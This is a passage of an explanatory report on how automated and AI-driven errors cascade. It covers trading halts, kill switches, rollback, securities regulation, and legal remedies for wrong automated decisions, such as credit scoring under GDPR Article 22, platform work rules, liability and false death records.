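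*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured how often an automatic halt stopped trading agents when there was no reason to. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the halt stopped 400 agents running on DeepSeek models an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. Raising the threshold to five cut this to 0.2 but gave less protection. For Gemini agents, which moved the price more because they bought after it fell, the figures were 2.4 and 1.5. A company that changes the model behind its agents therefore needs to tune the threshold again. The paper also concludes that the fast part of a trading agent should be a simple rule outside the language model.

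A *kill switch* stops a system at once. It should run outside the agent so that the agent cannot delay it. It does not reverse completed actions, and it can leave a task half done, such as a transfer that has taken money out of one account but not yet put it into another. It also works only on systems the company controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says more generally that a company can use fewer of the available controls as its agents deal with other organisations' agents. In the invoice case, the company could have switched off its own treasury software but not its lender's.

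*Rollback* restores an earlier state, such as yesterday's copy of a database. When that is impossible, a *compensating transaction* offsets the first action with a new one, such as a refund. After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges voided only trades at prices at least 60% away from a reference price, a total of 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Someone who had sold at half the reference price had to accept the loss. Voiding more trades would have hurt other people, since a buyer who had already resold the shares would have owed shares they no longer had. More people come to rely on an action the longer a company waits to reverse it.

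### Legal limits on automated trading

Securities regulators require many of these controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for their own trading, and block orders that would exceed these limits, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that only the broker may adjust the financial limits, and that the broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year.

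The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's system failed in 2012, and the SEC found that Knight had violated it. Brokers still make mistakes in applying it. *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, exempted some types of order, or had no procedure to ensure that temporary limit increases ended. Others used separate systems without adding up a customer's activity across them, the same weakness as five separate payment caps.

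EU law is more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, it must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unusual event. Firms also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, so they must know which program or trader sent each one. Firms must also be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market.

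The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to cancel a firm's orders on request if the firm is technically unable to cancel them itself. The rule also covers erroneous duplicate orders. An outside backup is useful because the fault that causes the bad orders may also disable the firm's own controls. Few companies that use AI agents for ordinary payments have such a backup, although a bank could offer one.

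ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had controls, but these varied and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding briefing distinguishes a *hard block*, which a trader cannot override, from a *soft block*, which warns the trader. It recommends that traders take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking "approve". Under the EU regulation, a firm can send an order that a hard block has stopped only if its risk department verifies the order and a designated person authorises it.

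ESMA also notes that some firms use AI to produce signals that conventional programs then trade on, often with no person in between. It wants firms to account for this when they set limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change.

These rules protect brokers and markets better than they protect individual customers. An agent could lose a customer's entire savings through orders too small to threaten the broker, so a limit designed to protect the broker might never block them. In June 2026, seven members of the US Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC whether it requires limits on funding, positions or order size, or approval of trades, when brokers let customers connect AI agents to their trading accounts.

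### Whether trading halts calm or hasten selling

Exchanges can also halt trading. On Euronext, a group of European exchanges, each share has a *price collar*, a band within which it can trade. If an order would push the price outside the band, the exchange either fills only the part that fits within it or stops trading in the share and restarts it with an auction, according to *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026). In the US, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

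A trading halt gives people time to find out whether a price or headline is wrong. But investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt may rush to sell before it, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. China introduced a market-wide halt at a 5% fall in January 2016. Falls triggered it on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities soon abolished it.

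In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market in which investors demand a lower price for shares they may be unable to sell. In the model, prices become more volatile as the market nears the threshold for a trading halt, and a halt becomes more likely. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the researchers found the same pattern in S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading rose near the threshold, and volatility rose faster as the threshold got closer.

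The four US halts in ten days of March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, are harder to interpret. The WFE, the international trade association for exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The WFE's members run the halts, so it has an interest in the result. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but cited the New York Stock Exchange's report that on three of the four days the market then stabilised near the 7% mark for most of the day.

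Four halts are too few to settle the question, and bad news can cause a large fall and high volatility with or without a halt. Hui Chen, who co-developed the model, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts. He recommends setting wider thresholds in more volatile markets and giving direct signs of disorder more weight than price alone.

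The case for halting trading is stronger when prices fall because of an error than when the bad news is real. In March 2020, the bad news was still true after a 15-minute halt, but a halt of that length may give someone time to deny a false headline or switch off a faulty selling program. In the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after a halt of only five seconds. But most errors don't cause the 7% fall needed to halt the whole market, so protection has to come mainly from limits on individual firms and shares. These limits can take effect very often in a crisis. In March 2020, trading paused in more than 28% of shares listed on the two main US exchanges, compared with 1.4% that January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

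### When a control does harm

A control is also automatic and can be wrong, as Aave's protective price limit was. It can also spread an error if its response adds to the problem. In the simulated market, an agent that had lost 3% of a full position had to stop trading, which kept agents from deepening a fall. If the limit had required agents to sell their holdings instead, it would have added to the selling it was meant to contain.

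Controls can also prolong harm when they apply to the repair as well as the original action. Moonwell's mandatory delay kept a false price in place for five days. A company can let staff skip the delay only to restore the last value known to be correct. This exception cannot introduce a new error, though it may restore a value that is out of date.

Caps on protective actions let some real threats through. Suppose a bank's software may freeze at most 200 accounts a day without approval, and staff need until the next day to approve more. If criminals hijack 1,000 accounts in one day, 800 stay open. If each missed fraud loses $450, the cap costs $360,000. But if a faulty update flags 20,000 innocent customers, and each wrongful freeze does $1,350 of harm, the cap reduces the damage from $27 million to $270,000. On these figures, the cap is worth having unless attacks of this kind are more than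 about 74 times as common as faulty updates of this kind.

Holds have a smaller cost that recurs every day. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments of $500 a day, and two of them are wrong and can't be recovered. A one-day hold on every payment would save $1,000 if staff caught both errors, but it would cost $1,250 if it made 5% of the payments late and each late payment incurred a $25 fee. Holding only the 50 most unusual payments would cost about $63 in late fees and save $500 if they included just one of the two errors.

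## Legal rights, liability and correction

Some errors get past every technical limit, and the people they harm depend on the law. Many legal protections apply only to an automated "decision", and a cascade has several steps that could count as one. Suppose a credit agency gives someone a score of 41, a bank's software rejects every applicant below 50, and a clerk sends the refusal. The rules on automated decisions may not apply if the clerk's letter counts as the decision, because a person made it. If the score counts instead, the rules do apply and the credit agency is accountable for it.

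### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits automated decisions about people. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, it applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 22 covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI, but it protects only human beings, so the company in the invoice case could not use it.

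The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a low score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score and received only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that its method was a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. Without this reading, the law would have had a gap, because the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. The case then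 went back to Germany for a ruling on whether a national exemption allows such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score. If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants below its cut-off, that suggests strong reliance but does not prove it, because a careful loan officer would also refuse most of them if the score were accurate. How long the officer spent on each file and what else they read would be better evidence.

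After the judgment, vendors can no longer safely defend themselves by saying that they only sell a score and don't make the final choice. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that only supply a score and treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A résumé-screening vendor could be in SCHUFA's position if employers never look at the applicants it marks "do not recommend". It would then need a lawful basis for each rejection and, in most cases, a way for applicants to have a person reconsider the decision.

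The vendor's legal position therefore depends on how its customers behave. A score can count as a decision at a bank that always follows it, but as only one piece of evidence at a bank that examines every file. A vendor can write a duty to review into its contracts, but it also needs to check how often customers decide against the score.

### Platform workers and high-risk AI in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is stricter than Article 22 for people who work through apps, including many who are self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions, give them the training and authority to overrule the software, and not punish them for doing so.

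The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. Uber's reviewers in the Ayyub case would have struggled to meet these standards.

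The directive gives the platform two weeks from the original decision to correct it, but also two weeks from a request for review to answer that request. A courier who asks for a review on day 10 might not get an answer until day 24, ten days after the correction was due. To comply, a platform therefore has to look for its own mistakes without waiting for complaints.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. A courier in Germany generally can't enforce the directive against a private company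 until Germany writes it into law, though Article 22 still applies.

The European Commission can take governments to court if they miss the deadline for adopting an EU law. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for adopting a law on whistleblowers late. But governments that rush may pass bad laws. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive on platform work to weaken workers' rights in other sectors.

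Under the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for employment and credit assessment, will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision.

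The duties apply to a hiring tool already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Act's credit category excludes fraud detection, so a fraud model that freezes bank accounts would not be high-risk under that category. A data-matching program that only follows rules written by people is generally not AI under the Act.

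### The UK and California

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to a person who can intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

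These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, found evidence that organisations apply this test inconsistently. It published draft guidance in March, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code. When HMRC suspended child benefit in 2025, it said that staff had made each decision. Under the new test, it would matter whether those staff had the evidence and the freedom to reach a different decision.

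California's privacy agency has written a more precise test of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, its rules will bind businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). These include decisions on lending, housing and employment, and businesses must explain their use of the technology and generally let people opt out, StateScoop reports. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025), so only clicking "approve" would not be enough.

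California's legislature has also passed two versions of a "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in October 2025, saying it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on harmless tools, as HR Dive reported. He signed the second, a narrower bill called SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under SB 947, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result and the employee must receive written notice. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 947 does not cover hiring or independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. It therefore would not help the applicants in Mobley v. Workday or a self-employed courier. Earlier drafts would have given workers a copy of the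 last 12 months of their data, but the final law requires only a description, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

The corroboration rule has a serious weakness. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a program counts an engineer's three months of leave as working time, a reviewer who checks the score against the same task counts will find that it matches. The law forbids using an output that the reviewer finds misleading, but the reviewer would have to know about the leave to see that this score is misleading.

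SB 947 is stronger on proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a dismissal, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That would help workers like those suing Meta, who do not have the company's records. However, the penalty is only $500 per violation. Employees also cannot sue under the law directly, although they may try to enforce it through another state law. Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas also restrict automated employment decisions.

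### Should the law require a human decision-maker?

A person can consider facts missing from the database and can later explain the decision to a court. People also work slowly, which limits how far an error can spread. If managers can properly consider 20 dismissals a day, a faulty update cannot cause 5,000 dismissals overnight. In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, presented human oversight as a way to prevent abuses.

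The main objection to requiring human involvement is that it may add cost without adding protection, because people often approve wrong outputs and sometimes overrule right ones. It can also cause dangerous delays. If a passenger reports an assault at 3 a.m., only a person may suspend the driver under the Platform Work Directive, which has no exception for emergencies, so a small platform would need staff on call all night. Businesses also complain about vague wording. California's chamber of commerce objected to SB 947's "overly broad definitions", according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law also does not define "primarily relies".

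Much of this disagreement concerns decisions that take something away. Few people would object to software that automatically restores a benefit, as HMRC's did for 5,327 families. The law could require a person to decide dismissals and benefit terminations, but allow a short automatic suspension after a serious safety report if someone reviews it within hours. It should also require employers and agencies to show that their reviewers catch errors, because a person can sign a decision without checking it.

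### Who is liable

Imagine that a developer sells access to a language model, and a vendor uses it to build software that scores shop workers. A retailer dismisses a worker because of a wrong score, and a second retailer refuses to hire the worker because of the dismissal. Each company can point to another:

| Company | Possible fault | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Did not warn of a known weakness | The vendor chose this use |
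| Vendor | Tested the scores poorly | The retailer chose to act on them |
| First retailer | Dismissed without checking | It trusted the vendor's figures |
| Second retailer | Did not ask about the dismissal | It had no reason to doubt the record |

The worker's strongest claim is usually against the first retailer, because employment law places duties on the employer whatever software it uses. Whether the retailer can recover the money from the vendor depends on their contract. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $20,000, and the retailer owes $300,000 to wrongly dismissed workers, the retailer bears at least $280,000. The vendor then has little financial reason to improve its testing.

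Some laws make it harder for companies to shift blame. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a victim can claim full compensation from any company responsible for the unlawful processing, and the responsible companies then divide the cost among themselves. The AI Act requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to give the provider the information it needs, and the 2026 regulation added fines for those that do not. California's AB 316 bars developers from arguing in court that their AI caused the harm autonomously, as Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) reports. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

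A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. It is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and people harmed by a defect will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not help someone who lost a job, a loan or a benefit.

Proof is difficult partly because different companies hold the evidence. The developer knows which version of the model was running, the vendor has the instructions it gave the model, and the retailer knows what its manager read. By the time a court asks for evidence, the developer may have retired the model. The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 to make proof easier for people harmed by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

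Causation can be impossible to prove even with complete records. Suppose 1,000 suitable people apply for jobs and employers would normally reject 900 of them. A faulty tool raises that to 940, so 40 people miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got. If nothing distinguishes those 40 from the other rejected applicants, each of the 940 has only about a 4% chance (40 out of 940) of being one of them. Even if the tool led employers to reject all 1,000, that chance would be only 10%. Courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so all 940 would lose their individual claims and the vendor would pay nothing. Group claims and regulators' penalties suit such cases better, since they can rely on the total harm.

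### Living people recorded as dead

A successful claim may reverse the first decision without reversing what other organisations did because of it. For example, a wrong death record at the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, can spread widely. The agency receives about 3 million reports of deaths a year from states, funeral homes, relatives and others. In 2025 it said that less than one-third of 1% were wrong, which could still mean up to about 10,000 living people wrongly reported dead each year. The first error can be as simple as a mistyped Social Security number, and data matching alone can cause the rest of the cascade.

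Once the agency records a death, it stops the person's benefits, and the government asks the bank to return any payments made after the supposed date of death. The agency shares its death records with other public bodies, and the Commerce Department sells a more limited file to banks, insurers and credit bureaus. A bank may then freeze the account, and a credit bureau may mark the person as deceased, which leads lenders to refuse them credit. The Seattle Times reported in 2025 that this had happened to Ned Johnson, an 82-year-old Seattle man. His bank took $5,201 from his account to return benefits, and his monthly payments stopped.

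In April 2025, The New York Times reported that US officials had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the death records to pressure them to leave the country. The plan relied on a cascade, because the entries would cut people off from jobs and bank accounts only if other organisations acted on them.

Someone wrongly recorded as dead normally has to visit a Social Security office with identification. The agency can correct its own record and provide a letter that confirms the mistake, but other organisations have to make the remaining repairs:

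| What went wrong | Who can correct it |
|---|---|
| Death record and stopped benefits | Social Security Administration |
| Money taken back from the account | The agency and the bank |
| Cancelled Medicare cover | Medicare and any private insurer |
| "Deceased" mark on a credit file | Each credit bureau, and any lender that reported the death |
| Frozen account or cancelled card | The bank or card company |
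| Late fees and missed rent | Each company or landlord owed money |

Later versions of the death file remove known mistakes, but a company that adds new deaths without processing the removals will keep the errors. A single uncorrected copy can block a mortgage years later. If 20 organisations hold a copy and each independently has a 95% chance of correcting it, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

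### Disputing a credit or background report

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people correct copies of wrong information held by credit bureaus and by companies that sell background checks to employers. After someone disputes an entry, the company must investigate without charge, normally within 30 days, and notify whoever supplied the information. It must correct or delete any entry that it finds is wrong or cannot verify.

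The Act also includes rules to stop the error from coming back. A supplier that finds its information was wrong must inform the other nationwide credit bureaus that received it. A bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that the entry is accurate, and the bureau must then tell the person. On request, the reporting company must also send the correction to employers who received the report in the past two years and to others who received it in the past six months. But people have to know about this right and name the recipients.

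An investigation may be little more than another automatic step. Credit bureaus commonly pass disputes to lenders through a system called e-OSCAR, which reduces many complaints to a short code. A lender that only checks the disputed entry against its own database will confirm the entry if the database contains the same error. The person can attach documents, such as the Social Security letter, but they help only if someone reads them.

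Thirty days is also too long for many job applicants. Victims cannot always claim damages, either. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court let people claim damages over the false alerts only if TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 people in the class had the same kind of alert on file but could not show concrete harm. They still had reason to want the alerts removed before anyone asked for a report.

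The GDPR gives more responsibility to the organisation that corrects the data. It must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and must name those recipients if the person asks. But neither law generally requires a lender that receives a correction to reconsider a loan it has already refused.

### What an adequate remedy includes

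A full remedy has to restore the person's status from the date of the error, as Australia's Fair Work Commission required for one Uber driver. It should also include lost pay. For example, if someone who normally earns $900 a week loses eight weeks' work and earns $1,500 elsewhere, their loss is $5,700 before interest. If they also paid $400 in late fees because of the lost income, the total is $6,100.

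Correcting the copies should include asking recipients to reconsider any decisions they based on them. Even then, some losses are permanent. If someone falsely marked as deceased has to wait a year for a $300,000 mortgage and interest rates rise from 5% to 6% in the meantime, the delay costs about $3,000 in the first year of the loan alone. Back pay or a corrected credit report does not cover that loss, so the person also needs compensation.

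In practice, people often receive little or no compensation. The few families whom HMRC compensated for the child benefit suspensions received an average of about £63 each. Few people can document every late fee or missed opportunity, and a lawsuit over £63 would cost far more than it recovered. With a small fixed payment to everyone affected, and the option to claim more for larger losses, people would not have to document small losses or sue over them.

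The organisation that made the error should also send the corrections, because it can do so more easily than the person affected, who may not know who holds their data. To do this, it needs to record where each output goes when it sends it. A bank that logs every company it told about a frozen account can notify them all on the day it discovers the mistake.
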